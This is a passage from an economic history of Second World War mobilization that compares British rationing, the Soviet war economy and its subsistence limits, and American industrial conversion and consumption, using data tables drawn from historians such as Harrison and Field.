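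Bread, potatoes, most vegetables, fish, beer, tobacco and restaurant meals were never rationed during the war. Bread and potatoes mattered most, because anyone who was still hungry could fill up on them. People spent some of the money they could not spend elsewhere on beer, tobacco and cinema tickets, and heavy taxes on these returned much of it to the government.

### What people consumed

The official history gives consumer spending at constant 1938 prices, and the table divides it by population to give consumption per head.

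| Consumption per head, 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consumption | 90 | 85 | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| Food | 87 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 84 |
| Clothing | 83 | 62 | 61 | 55 | 61 |
| Household goods | 78 | 59 | 45 | 39 | 36 |
| Private motoring | 33 | 26 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 93 | 97 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| Tobacco | 97 | 107 | 112 | 111 | 110 |
| Entertainment | 79 | 112 | 129 | 131 | 132 |

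The spending figures cover the United Kingdom, but the population figures cover only Great Britain. This should make little difference, since Northern Ireland was small and both populations grew slowly. Howlett's *Fighting with Figures* puts the United Kingdom's population growth over the war at about 3 percent.

People gave up most of what they could postpone or do without. By 1943 private motoring had almost disappeared, and purchases of household goods had fallen by three-fifths. People kept using the clothes and furniture they already owned, so for a few years their standard of living fell less than their purchases did. In a longer war, those goods would have worn out.

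The table probably exaggerates the loss of food. It counts soldiers in the population but leaves out the food the armed forces gave them, which the official figures list separately with their other income in kind. If all of that income had been food, the fall in food per head by 1943 would be 11 percent instead of 20. The true figure is between the two. The table also measures food by value, so a family that replaced meat with potatoes could show a fall while eating as many calories as before.

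Britain's food supply held up well given how much of it had come from overseas. Imports under the Ministry of Food's program fell from 22 million tons a year before the war to 10.6 million in 1942. Harrison credits the increase in home-grown calories and an administration that could distribute scarce supplies. Britain could also stop importing much of its animal feed and grow more grain and potatoes for people.

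The table also shows that consumption per head fell by 10 percent in 1940, when the military burden had already reached 44 percent. Points, clothing coupons and post-war credits did not yet exist, so rationing and the 1941 budget cannot explain the fastest part of the British shift. The government had cut the supplies available for civilian goods, and shoppers paid more for what was left. Consumer prices rose 18 percent in 1940 and 12 percent in 1941, partly because imports cost more, then 7 percent in 1942 and 2 or 3 percent a year afterwards. Rapid inflation ended as the 1941 measures took effect, but food subsidies and price controls were also in place, so we cannot say how much each contributed. The 1941 measures probably did more to make the new level of consumption bearable than to bring it about.

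### Fairness, consent and hidden losses

The case that rationing was fair rests largely on what happened to the poorest. Gazeley, Newell and colleagues (2022) found in *How hungry were the poor in late 1930s Britain?* that households with an unemployed head had diets with about 20 percent less energy than those whose head had work. Registered unemployment in Great Britain fell from 1.27 million in June 1939 to 60,000 in June 1943. Many of the worst-fed families could now afford their full ration, so they may well have eaten better while the average fell.

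Health figures are consistent with this. Infant mortality in England and Wales rose in 1940 and 1941 but by 1944 was well below its pre-war rate. Rationing was probably not the only cause, because jobs, cheap milk for mothers and children, and new drugs became available in the same years.

The black market is harder to assess. Official statistics omit illegal sales, and the number of convictions depends on how many inspectors were looking as well as how many people broke the rules. This gap is serious for judging whether rationing was fair. It matters less for judging mobilization, because butter sold illegally had usually been meant for another civilian, so the sale took nothing from the army.

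Some of the evidence on public consent comes from a survey directed by Charles Madge, which Sayers says influenced the Treasury. Most respondents preferred to cut consumption through comprehensive rationing, many preferred compulsory saving, and hardly anyone wanted rising prices. They also accepted almost any burden the nation's leaders considered necessary. The survey is better evidence than Wood's own statement, in Hansard's *Finance Bill*, that the country broadly agreed with his budget. But the respondents lived under bombing and feared invasion, so their answers are weak evidence of what a population would accept for a less urgent purpose.

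A final objection, which is right in one sense, is that rationing hid the loss instead of reducing it. Holding prices down while incomes rose produced repressed inflation, which is excess demand that controls keep from raising prices. The official cost-of-living index rose by only about one point between December 1941 and December 1945, although the average price of everything consumers bought rose by about a seventh between 1941 and 1945. Neither figure counts the hours people spent in queues, and price indexes usually miss some of the decline in quality. Sayers concedes that shortages and queues lasted until the end of the war, and rationing continued for years after it.

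The quantities in the table, however, show a clear loss whether or not prices reflected scarcity. The 18 percent fall in consumption per head probably understates how much worse off the average person was, because it leaves out queues, poorer quality and having to buy goods that people would not have chosen.

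## The Soviet Union, 1940 to 1945: war production in a shrinking economy

Germany and Britain funded part of their war effort through economic growth. The Soviet Union, which Germany invaded in June 1941, more than doubled its war spending while its output shrank, and its civilians were already poor before the war.

The country also had no large pool of unemployed workers in 1940, and 57 percent of its working population farmed. According to Harrison's 1998 chapter, a farm worker produced only a third as much as a worker elsewhere, so millions of people had to stay on the land to feed the army and the towns.

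### Reserve capacity and evacuation

Soviet leaders had prepared for a major war since the 1920s. They built specialized arms factories and also placed arms orders with civilian plants throughout industry, and many of those plants could switch to war production immediately. Harrison (1988) considers this reserve capacity one of the main reasons mobilization worked.

In the 1930s the government also made arms factories adopt standard designs and interchangeable parts, over the objections of engineers who were used to altering designs as they went. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, suggests that this experience was more valuable than the weapons. Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and over 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but much of the army's stock in 1941 was soon lost or proved unusable.

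Soviet war plans assumed that the army would hold the frontier, so nobody had planned to move the many factories in the west. On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of a Leningrad tank works to look into moving to the Urals, and on the third he set up a committee to evacuate industry. More than 1,500 enterprises had moved east by the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in 1942. By a rough estimate, up to an eighth of all industrial assets moved.

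Some plants restarted quickly. The Kharkov tractor factory was evacuated in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Vasilii Emelyanov, a manager whom Stalin sent to the Urals to restart tank production, recalled that workers there set up a heavy press within a fortnight, a job that took four to six months in peacetime. Memoirs like his tend to record the successes. Other factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

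### Production by decree

For the first eighteen months of the war, members of Stalin's war cabinet each ran one priority with dictatorial powers. Beria had armaments and ammunition, Malenkov aircraft, Molotov tanks and Kaganovich the railways. The government ordered the rest of the economy to rely on local resources. It treated people who left war work without permission as deserters, and courts sentenced hundreds of thousands of them to prisons and labor camps.

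The table gives Harrison's reconstruction of the Soviet national accounts, with output in billions of rubles at 1937 prices. The totals include some sectors that the table omits.

| | Output, 1940 | 1942 | 1944 | Workers (millions), 1940 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense industry | 10.5 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Armed forces | 7.9 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 26.1 | 32.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
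| Agriculture | 69.9 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| Transport and communications | 19.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Construction | 10.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Whole economy | 253.9 | 166.8 | 220.3 | 86.8 | 54.7 |

The defense industry nearly quadrupled its output in two years with only about 50% more workers. Output per worker more than doubled because factories made fewer models in much longer runs. In civilian industry and on farms, output per worker fell by about a fifth, so each ton of grain or steel took more labor, which made it harder to release people for the war.

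The 2.7 million workers in the defense industry were a small part of those who worked for the war. Others mined coal for the arms factories or grew food for the soldiers. Harrison counted them with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. By this measure, the war effort used 16 percent of the working population in 1940 and 52 percent in 1942.

Rule by decree saved the arms factories but left the industries that supplied them short of resources. Steel and fuel output fell as much as consumer goods output, and arms plants risked standing idle for lack of metal, power or food for their workers. By the end of 1941, officials had to give steel, coal, electricity, transport and workers' housing the same priority as weapons. They first did this through crash programs, each of which fixed one shortage when it became intolerable. By November 1942 the government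 had limited military recruitment, and a new Operations Bureau in the war cabinet took over decisions about economic priorities.

The economy became more balanced in 1943. B. Sukharevskii, head of the national accounts section of Gosplan, the state planning commission, reported that year that arms factories could process far more metal than the mills supplied, a shortage that forced the government to invest in metallurgy again. Better planning probably explains only part of the improvement. Harrison considers it more a consequence than a cause of recovery, since victory at Stalingrad and growing Allied aid gave planners resources to allocate.

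### Food and hunger

Harrison estimates that household consumption per worker fell to about three-fifths of its 1940 level in 1943 and recovered to four-fifths in 1944. It was lowest in 1943, even though output had begun to recover, because investment also recovered that year. In 1942 the country had made no gross investment. It let machines and buildings wear out and ran down its stocks, which left a little more to consume.

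Unlike Britain's flat ration, the Soviet ration covered only about half the population, mainly soldiers and public employees, and depended on a person's job and status. Bread supplied 80 to 90 percent of the calories and protein in the ration. Even the full official amount could keep only a privileged minority of essential workers alive, and shops did not always have it. Everyone else had to find more food from garden plots, workplace farms or farmers' markets. Some people forged ration cards or stole food, and courts sometimes had them shot.

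Collective farmers generally had no ration and lived on food from their own plots and what was left of the harvest after the state took its share. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, reports that the state took 38 percent of the grain harvest in 1940 and 47 percent in 1942. Its share of meat rose from 43 to 68 percent, although both meat figures are too high because they compare live animals with dressed meat.

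The state took a larger share of the harvest but got less food, because the harvest had collapsed. If grain fell in line with total farm output, the state's grain halved, while the grain left on the farms fell by two-thirds. The number of collective farmers fell by about half, mostly through occupation and conscription, so those who remained had roughly 30 percent less grain each, counting the grain used for seed and animal feed. They also had few horses or tractors. One woman from a farm near Moscow remembered eight or ten women harnessing themselves together to pull a plow.

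*Industry and the Economy* puts premature civilian deaths behind Soviet lines in 1942 at 2,000 or more a day, or over 700,000 for the year. A disproportionate number of the dead were prisoners in labor camps or people in besieged Leningrad. One in five camp prisoners died that year of hunger, cold and overwork. In Siberia, far from the fighting, the death rate reached 29 per thousand in the towns, compared with 21 in the countryside.

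In a 1998 chapter, Harrison attributes a million deaths in Leningrad, two-fifths of the city's prewar population, to hunger and related causes. His later account gives the same total but includes soldiers on the Leningrad front and people who died of wounds, so hunger probably killed fewer than a million. Historians have never counted civilian deaths in the rear in as much detail as military deaths. Recorded death rates fell after 1942, which Harrison attributes to the earlier deaths of the weakest people rather than to better conditions.

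### The subsistence floor

These deaths show that the government had come up against a limit. The subsistence floor is the consumption below which people can no longer work or survive. Suppose an economy has N people who each produce y on average and each need s to keep living and working. Total output is Ny, and Ns of it must go to subsistence. At most N(y − s) is left for other purposes. Dividing by total output gives

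largest divertible share = 1 − s / y.

Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, uses a broader floor that he calls the civilian replacement minimum, which is the civilian spending needed to keep both the population and the capital stock from shrinking. He conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 could not cover this minimum and also replace the army's losses. He gives the minimum no ruble value, but the accounts allow a rough guess. The table divides the accounts' figures by the working population because the number of people under Soviet control in 1942 is uncertain.

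| Rubles per worker, 1937 prices | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2,930 | 3,050 | 3,250 |
| Net imports | 0 | 140 | 330 |
| War spending | 510 | 1,850 | 1,980 |
| Left for everything else | 2,420 | 1,340 | 1,600 |

In 1942, when 1,340 rubles of output per worker remained after war spending, people were dying of hunger and capital was wearing out. In 1943, with 1,600, the economy began to recover. If the minimum needed to avoid such decline was 1,500, a figure chosen for illustration, the country could have diverted at most 51 percent of its own output of 3,050 rubles per worker in 1942 (1 − 1,500/3,050). It actually diverted 56 percent, after subtracting imports. Civilians had somewhat more each than the table suggests, because soldiers' upkeep again counts as war spending. But soldiers made up about a fifth of the working population in both years, so the comparison between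 them holds.

A fall in output per worker lowers the limit quickly, because the floor stays where it is.

| Output per worker, rubles | Largest amount divertible | Largest share, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3,050 | 1,550 | 51 |
| 2,745 (a tenth lower) | 1,245 | 45 |
| 2,030 (a third lower) | 530 | 26 |

If output per worker falls by a third, the amount available for war falls by two-thirds. A country with four times the Soviet output per worker, and the same minimum needed per worker for non-war uses, could divert 88 percent of its output to war. After losing a third of its output, it could still divert 82 percent of what remained.

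Total Soviet output fell between 1940 and 1942 because the country lost people and territory. Output per worker rose slightly, because a smaller proportion of workers farmed and arms factories had become much more productive. By the formula alone, the limit should have risen a little.

The formula does not account for the hunger because it treats all output as interchangeable, and tank factories cannot produce food. Farm output per member of the working population fell by 38 percent in those two years. When a country cannot import enough food or move workers back to farms in time, food per head is a better guide to the limit than output per head.

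### How long the 1942 effort could have lasted

A country can stay below the broader floor for a while by using up what it already has. In his 1988 article, Harrison judged that the Soviet Union probably could not have kept up its 1942 rate of domestic mobilization for more than a year. By 2008 he thought the war effort could not have lasted "beyond a few more months" without relief.

There is good evidence that the war effort was using up resources. Stocks of materials were falling, and the army was losing about 9,000 soldiers a day to death or capture, equivalent over a year to about 6 percent of the working population. *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison, 1993) recounts that Sukharevskii similarly argued in 1945 that the early gains had come from longer hours, lower living standards, stockpiles and transfers from civilian production, and that these sources had run out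 by 1943.

How soon the war effort would have failed is much less certain. Capital wore out at a rate of about 12 billion rubles a year, or 7 percent of output. Unless the capital stock was worth unusually little, a year without replacement would have reduced it by only a few percent, too little to stop production within months. Shortages of food, steel and fuel could have stopped it that quickly, but nobody can say when. Harrison wrote in 2005 that we cannot measure how close the economy was to collapse.

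The Soviet Union spent 94 billion rubles of its own output on the war in each of 1942, 1943 and 1944. The share of output this took fell from 56 to 51 and then 43 percent only because output grew. The country probably could not have sustained this spending if its economy had stayed as small as it was in 1942.

### Why official figures showed a smaller shift

When Harrison made his 1988 judgment, he put war spending in 1942 at 75 percent of national income. He later put it at 61 percent of GNP. His estimates changed so much because Soviet statistics were a poor basis for them.

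One official series, published in the Soviet Union from 1965, put military spending at 11 percent of national income in 1940, 40 percent in 1942 and 44 percent in 1943. Harrison traced it to Gosplan's wartime and postwar papers. The series counted only material goods, and it left out some of those. For 1940 it included 15 billion rubles for soldiers' consumption, but defense spending on their pay, food and kit was probably nearly 30 billion. It also left out the army's fuel and transport. Price changes do not explain why the figures were so low, because the series already used constant 1940 prices.

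Another published series rose from 15 to "57-58" percent, but Harrison found that the first figure covered only the army and navy budget, while the second came from a broader total. Measured consistently, the broader total rose from 19 percent in 1940 to 58 percent in 1943.

Harrison's early attempts show how hard it was to measure the war's share of output. When he valued everything at 1937 prices in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944* (1989), war spending came to 101 percent of net national product in 1943, which left nothing for civilians except imports. At current prices, it was under 30 percent in 1944. He rejected both results and used the labor that consumer goods required to estimate their actual production cost, which put the war's share at nearly four-fifths in 1943. He admitted that this only gave "numerical expression to the prior opinions with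 which I started".

Harrison lowered his estimate of defense's share of output to about two-thirds in 1993 and then to 61 percent, partly because the Soviet archives provided better data and partly because he changed the denominator from net to gross output. The figure is still uncertain by a few percentage points, but Gosplan's 58 percent is close to Harrison's 61, given how different their methods were. Both count the whole defense budget at prewar prices.

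## The United States, 1940 to 1944: converting factories

The United States had very little arms industry in 1940, whereas the Soviet Union entered the war with a large one. In *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, Gropman (1996) describes soldiers on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 carrying broomsticks instead of rifles and using trucks to represent tanks. By 1944, on Raymond Goldsmith's estimates, the country was making 50 percent more munitions than Germany and Britain combined. It did this by converting civilian factories, building new ones and diverting materials from civilian goods.

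| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions, $ billion at 1944 prices | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Combat aircraft, thousands | – | – | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, thousands | – | – | 27.0 | 38.5 | 20.5 |
| Major naval vessels | – | – | 1,854 | 2,654 | 2,247 |

The dollar figures are Goldsmith's, and the counts are Harrison's. Munitions output more than quadrupled in 1942 and nearly doubled in 1943, then grew by only a tenth in 1944. As in Germany, spending rose earlier than production. In 1942 the American military burden was already about three-quarters of its 1943 level, while munitions output was just over half.

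The slowdown in 1944 followed cuts in military orders and does not mean that factories had reached their limit. By mid-1943, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), it was clear that the country would soon have more than enough weapons to win, and the services began to order less. Tank production fell by nearly half in 1944.

### How long it took

How long the United States took to mobilize fully depends on the starting date. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943. That was 23 months after Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but 42 months after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, as Germany overran France.

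Field's evidence favors the later start. Barely 5 percent of real defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Pearl Harbor. By then, factories had finished only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build, and the government had rationed almost nothing except machine tools.

However, Hacker (2025) points out in *Arsenal of Democracy* that most of the new munitions plants were built and running before the United States entered the war. The army had also spent the 1920s and 1930s identifying scarce materials and paying firms to study how they would make weapons. Its planners expected mobilization to take 18 months, but it took several years.

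Both accounts can be right, because a factory costs much less than the weapons it makes. A small share of the spending could therefore have paid for much of the preparation. A country that had not started preparing before the attack would probably have needed longer than 23 months.

People at the time found the pace hard to predict. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, who later worked on war production for the government, judged that the country lacked the capacity to meet Roosevelt's target of 50,000 aircraft. The country built about twice that many in 1944 alone.

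### The car industry

Car makers were the obvious firms to convert. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) reports that in 1939 they used 18 percent of the country's steel, 80 percent of its rubber, 34 percent of its lead and between 10 and 14 percent of its copper, tin and aluminum. In 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed that car makers produce aircraft.

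Company executives rejected the plan. The historian Christopher Tassava explains that managers in many industries feared that if they converted, they would lose customers to competitors who did not. The timing was also bad for Reuther, because car production in the first half of 1941 was approaching its 1929 level after a decade of depression.

The government ended this problem by making every company stop producing civilian cars in February 1942. The companies converted fully during that year but did not contribute much to aircraft production until 1943.

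Factories could switch faster when the new product resembled the old one. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested monthly indexes of munitions output for sudden changes in trend. Total output and most of its components began to grow much faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, but combat and motor vehicles showed no such break. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest this is because the army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines, without waiting for anyone to build or convert a plant. Aircraft required different tools and materials, and much closer tolerances.

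Ford's best-known contribution to the war, the Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit, was newly built rather than converted. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, months before Pearl Harbor, and the plant reached full output only in 1944. Its L-shaped assembly line was a mile long and at one point produced 500 B-24 bombers a month, according to Air Force Magazine (2013). Although the largest car makers had more experience of mass production than anyone else, Ford still took about three years to go from an empty site to full production of a complicated product.

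Stopping car production did free materials immediately. The indexes below, from Tassava, show why that was important.

| Output, 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 245 | 630 | 1,706 | 2,842 |
| Shipbuilding | 159 | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 |
| Aluminum | 126 | 189 | 318 | 561 |
| Steel | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 |

Between 1941 and 1943 shipbuilding grew almost fivefold, but steel production grew by only 18 percent. Most of the steel for the extra ships, tanks and guns must have come from civilian uses. Aluminum output, by contrast, tripled in the same two years, so aircraft makers could get much of what they needed from new supply.

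### New plants

Conversion accounts for only part of the war economy's equipment. Field estimates how much government-owned plant added to the privately owned capital in manufacturing.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned capital, percent of private | 8 | 27 | 41 | 50 |

By 1944, the government owned about a third of the capital in American manufacturing. Much of this belonged to the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that paid for factories and leased them to private firms. Few firms would have built these plants with their own money, since most of the demand for their output was going to disappear when the war ended.

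These figures also limit what we can conclude from Hacker's point about early construction. The ratio of government-owned to private capital in 1941 was only about a sixth of what it would be in 1944. The plants running before Pearl Harbor probably made mainly ammunition and explosives, while most of the government's capacity for making aircraft and basic materials came later.

New plants took time even after the money was available. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that in aircraft manufacturing, floor space in use tended to lag spending on buildings and machines by about nine months. Workers then had to learn to make the product.

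Merchant shipbuilding started expanding early, so the industry was already growing when wartime demand arrived. American yards built only 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1936. Congress then set up the Maritime Commission, which paid for new and larger yards. Those yards delivered 106 ships between 1938 and 1940 and almost as many in 1941 alone.

The government had to create a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all supplies of natural rubber, which the United States could not produce at home. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, many people had foreseen this risk, and stockpiles or synthetic production could have reduced it. The country made no synthetic rubber in 1939 and 820,000 tons in 1945, according to the history magazine American Heritage. Ending car production saved a great deal of rubber, but trucks and aircraft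 still needed tires, and converting other industries could not supply them.

### Rationing steel, copper and aluminum

In early 1942 the armed services were ordering more than the economy could make. Kuznets may have been the first to identify this "feasibility problem", in a memo that March. The government had frozen many prices, so firms could not simply outbid each other for scarce metal, and officials needed another way to allocate it.

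Officials first used a system of priorities. An agency rated each contract, and a manufacturer had to finish higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones. This works if only a few orders have the top rating. But officials could avoid blame for late orders by giving every contract the highest rating, and contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers. Soon almost everything was rated A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added ratings above those.

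The underlying problem was that ratings ranked orders but did not limit their total. If mills can supply 100 tons of steel and customers hold top-rated orders for 130, the ratings cannot determine which 30 tons to refuse. Some firms will get all their steel, and others will be unable to finish their tanks for lack of parts.

Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, took charge of the new War Production Board in January 1942. He let the army and navy keep placing orders without the board's approval, probably because the board lacked the staff to review them. The board then asked manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks in detail so that it could decide how much of each material every firm could buy. This scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, covered a long list of materials and quickly overwhelmed the officials who ran it.

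Late in 1942 Nelson persuaded the services to reduce their demands for 1943. In November the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Seven "claimant agencies", including the army, the navy and the office that handled civilian supplies, told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment. Each agency had to fit its programs to its allotment and divide the metal among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. Each share carried a number, and steel mills filled only orders that came with one. Cheating could lead to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

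This fixed the main defect of priorities, because the tickets stood for quantities. It also required less central planning, since each agency and contractor decided how to use its own share and the board no longer had to know what every factory needed. Makers of parts that went to many customers, such as bearings, got their tickets directly from the board.

The fourth quarter of 1943 shows how the plan worked for carbon steel.

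| | Million short tons |
|---|---|
| Expected supply | 15.4 |
| Agencies' requests | 19.6 |
| Board's allotments | 16.9 |

The agencies requested 27.5 percent more than the mills could supply, partly because they expected the board to cut their requests. The board cut them by about a seventh but still allotted about 10 percent more than the mills could supply, possibly to keep pressure on the mills.

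### Whether the plan made the difference

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Annual figures seem to support this, because munitions output rose by more than three-quarters from 1942 to 1943, the year the plan took effect.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late. It began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, by which time monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. They tested for changes in the trend of total output and found none between the jump of January 1942 and a slowdown around the end of 1943. Ammunition output did speed up in February 1943, but that was before the trial began.

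By then the metals were no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October. Both then fell because customers ordered less. In the third quarter, agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel that the board had allotted to them. If factories had been desperate for steel, little of that allotment would have gone unused.

The timing makes it hard to believe that the plan caused most of the increase in output, but it does not show that rationing was useless. An index of total munitions can rise even when factories are making the wrong weapons, and Alan Milward suggested that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. The services' agreement in late 1942 to cut their programs may also have helped balance supply and demand before the tickets arrived.

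Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that munitions were slow to appear because plants and weapons take time to build, and that the market did much of the coordination. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849. The monthly figures fit the first claim well, but they do not show how much of the coordination the market did.

The government was still reorganizing while output soared. Gropman notes that it took from August 1939 to May 1943 to set up all the agencies that supervised mobilization, and he thinks better management could have produced more weapons sooner. Even so, most of the increase in munitions output came under agencies that contemporaries and later historians considered failures.

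### What aircraft plants learned

American factories also seemed to become much more efficient as they gained experience. The usual examples are bombers and Liberty ships, a type of standardized cargo ship. The more of them a plant or yard had built, the fewer hours of labor it needed for the next one. Economists call this a learning curve, and it influenced later theories of economic growth.

However, hours can fall without learning. A shipyard can save labor by installing better cranes or by welding less carefully. The government also preferred to order from plants that could deliver, so a plant may have built more aircraft because it was already productive, rather than the reverse.

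In monthly records from 61 aircraft plants, Ilzetzki found that production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive during the previous year. A standard learning curve estimate would have counted that earlier advantage as an effect of experience.

Ilzetzki looked for changes in demand that did not depend on a particular plant's performance. Commanders chose among bombers, fighters and transport aircraft mainly for military reasons, so when other plants built more bombers, a given bomber line could also expect more orders. He used these national changes to predict each line's output, then compared its productivity with that of other lines over the following months.

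His records also make it easier to account for differences in quality and capital. The army bought standardized models and customized them elsewhere, so two aircraft of the same model were nearly identical when they left the production line. Plants reported the hours of work that went into the last aircraft they delivered each month. They also reported the floor space they used, which served as a measure of capital.

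A plant that received 10 percent more demand than others became about 3 percent more productive within a year. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already using their machines and workers intensively at the start of the war. Plants with spare capacity could meet new orders by adding shifts, but those without it had to find better methods, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". These constrained plants were more likely to replace custom work with production lines, sent more work to outside suppliers, and did more to keep absenteeism down.

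Most of the contracts repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft. Like the cost-plus contracts in Germany, they gave firms little reason to cut costs. But the fee rewarded firms for delivering more aircraft, and in a crowded plant that required higher productivity.

Ilzetzki could not cleanly separate the effect of experience from the effect of current demand, because lines that were producing more in a given month had nearly always produced more in total. His estimate also leaves out any improvement that all the lines shared, because he compared lines with each other.

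In his data for the whole industry, the number of aircraft built per month rose to about 3.5 times its January 1942 level, while hours worked and floor space both rose to about 2.5 times theirs. Each unit of labor and floor space therefore yielded about 40 percent more aircraft, and the aircraft were heavier too. This gain was large, but more than two-thirds of the growth in the number of aircraft still came from using more labor and floor space.

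### Whether manufacturing as a whole became less productive

Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war. His measure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labor and capital. He compares 1941 with 1948, because in both years factories mainly made civilian goods and prices were more meaningful than in wartime. With output and labor growth from his 2018 paper and capital growth from his 2025 article, in percent per year, the calculation is

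productivity growth = output − 0.7 × labor − 0.3 × capital

= 1.98 − 0.7 × 1.94 − 0.3 × 6.75 = −1.40.

Between 1929 and 1941 it had grown by about 3 percent a year.

The result depends heavily on the government's new factories. Output per hour barely changed between 1941 and 1948. In 2018, when Field counted only privately owned capital, he found a decline of 0.55 percent a year. Including government-owned plants raises capital growth from 3.9 to 6.75 percent and accounts for the rest of the fall. Much of that equipment was specialized for weapons no longer needed after 1945, so the 1948 figure partly reflects wartime investment that had lost its use.

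Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, which would leave it about a tenth lower. This wartime estimate is less reliable because about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no market price. The B-29 bomber, for example, cost about three times as much as the B-24 but flew farther, carried more and had a pressurized cabin. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, its higher price reflected a large increase in real output. If it was worth only two, a third of its measured value was inflation. Field converted factory output to constant prices using indexes for consumer goods, which may not suit bombers.

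The alternative statistics are also weak. Commerce Department statisticians lacked good enough data to estimate munitions prices during the war, so they assumed prices were flat. More than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production in 1944 was based on hours worked, which officials had adjusted upward for assumed productivity gains, so the index cannot be used to test whether productivity rose.

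Field also relies on descriptions of factory operations. In 1942 firms ran short of materials, hoarded them and often had to stop production lines to wait for parts. These problems would have reduced efficiency, but the descriptions do not show by how much.

The economist Robert Gordon disagrees with Field. He argues that firms learned to produce efficiently under wartime pressure and kept that knowledge afterwards, because people do not forget. Field replies that most of the learning concerned particular products, and that factories stopped making most of them when the war ended or earlier.

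Ilzetzki's findings can be correct even if Field is right about manufacturing as a whole. Suppose a factory makes $100 worth of tractors per hour of work and then switches to tanks. At first it makes $50 worth of tanks per hour, and after a year it makes $75 worth. Its productivity in making tanks has risen by half, but its output per hour is still a quarter lower than before the switch. Kuznets similarly estimated during the war that war industries in early 1943 were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, although he had to rely on many conjectures.

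## American civilian consumption, 1941 to 1945

American civilians had to go without some goods because car plants were making aircraft parts and most of the new steel went into ships and tanks. Economists disagree about how much civilians gave up. The usual view is that the country fought the war without cutting civilian consumption overall. Harrison wrote in 1988 that household consumption kept rising and that the United States, unlike Britain, never became a "shortage" economy. The economist Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that this wartime prosperity was an accounting illusion and that consumers became worse off after 1941.

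### The official figures

The main official measure is the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real personal consumption expenditures (chain-type quantity index)*, which tracks the quantity of goods and services consumers bought. The second row of the table is this index divided by the population, including soldiers, given in *Per capita disposable income in current and 1948 dollars, 1929-49*, a postwar government table.

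| Consumption, 1941 = 100 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 89 | 93 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 103 | 110 |
| Per head | 90 | 94 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 105 |

Total consumption fell only in 1942. Consumption per person fell by 3 percent that year and did not pass its 1941 level until 1945. Harrison's statement is therefore true of total consumption after 1942, but not of the average person's consumption in the first years of the war.

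Consumption changed much more as a share of output than in absolute terms. Its share of GDP fell from 69 percent in 1940 to 63 percent in 1941 and under 54 percent in 1942, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. Consumers still bought 7 percent more in 1941 than in 1940 because output was growing so fast.

The mix of goods also changed. The bureau publishes separate series for new motor vehicles, durable goods, food and drink bought for home use, clothing and footwear, services, and food services (meals served outside the home).

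| Total consumption, 1941 = 100 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New motor vehicles | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All durable goods | 64 | 57 | 53 | 58 |
| Food and drink for home use | 100 | 97 | 101 | 107 |
| Clothing and footwear | 104 | 114 | 110 | 114 |
| All services | 105 | 114 | 120 | 127 |
| Food services | 111 | 131 | 150 | 169 |

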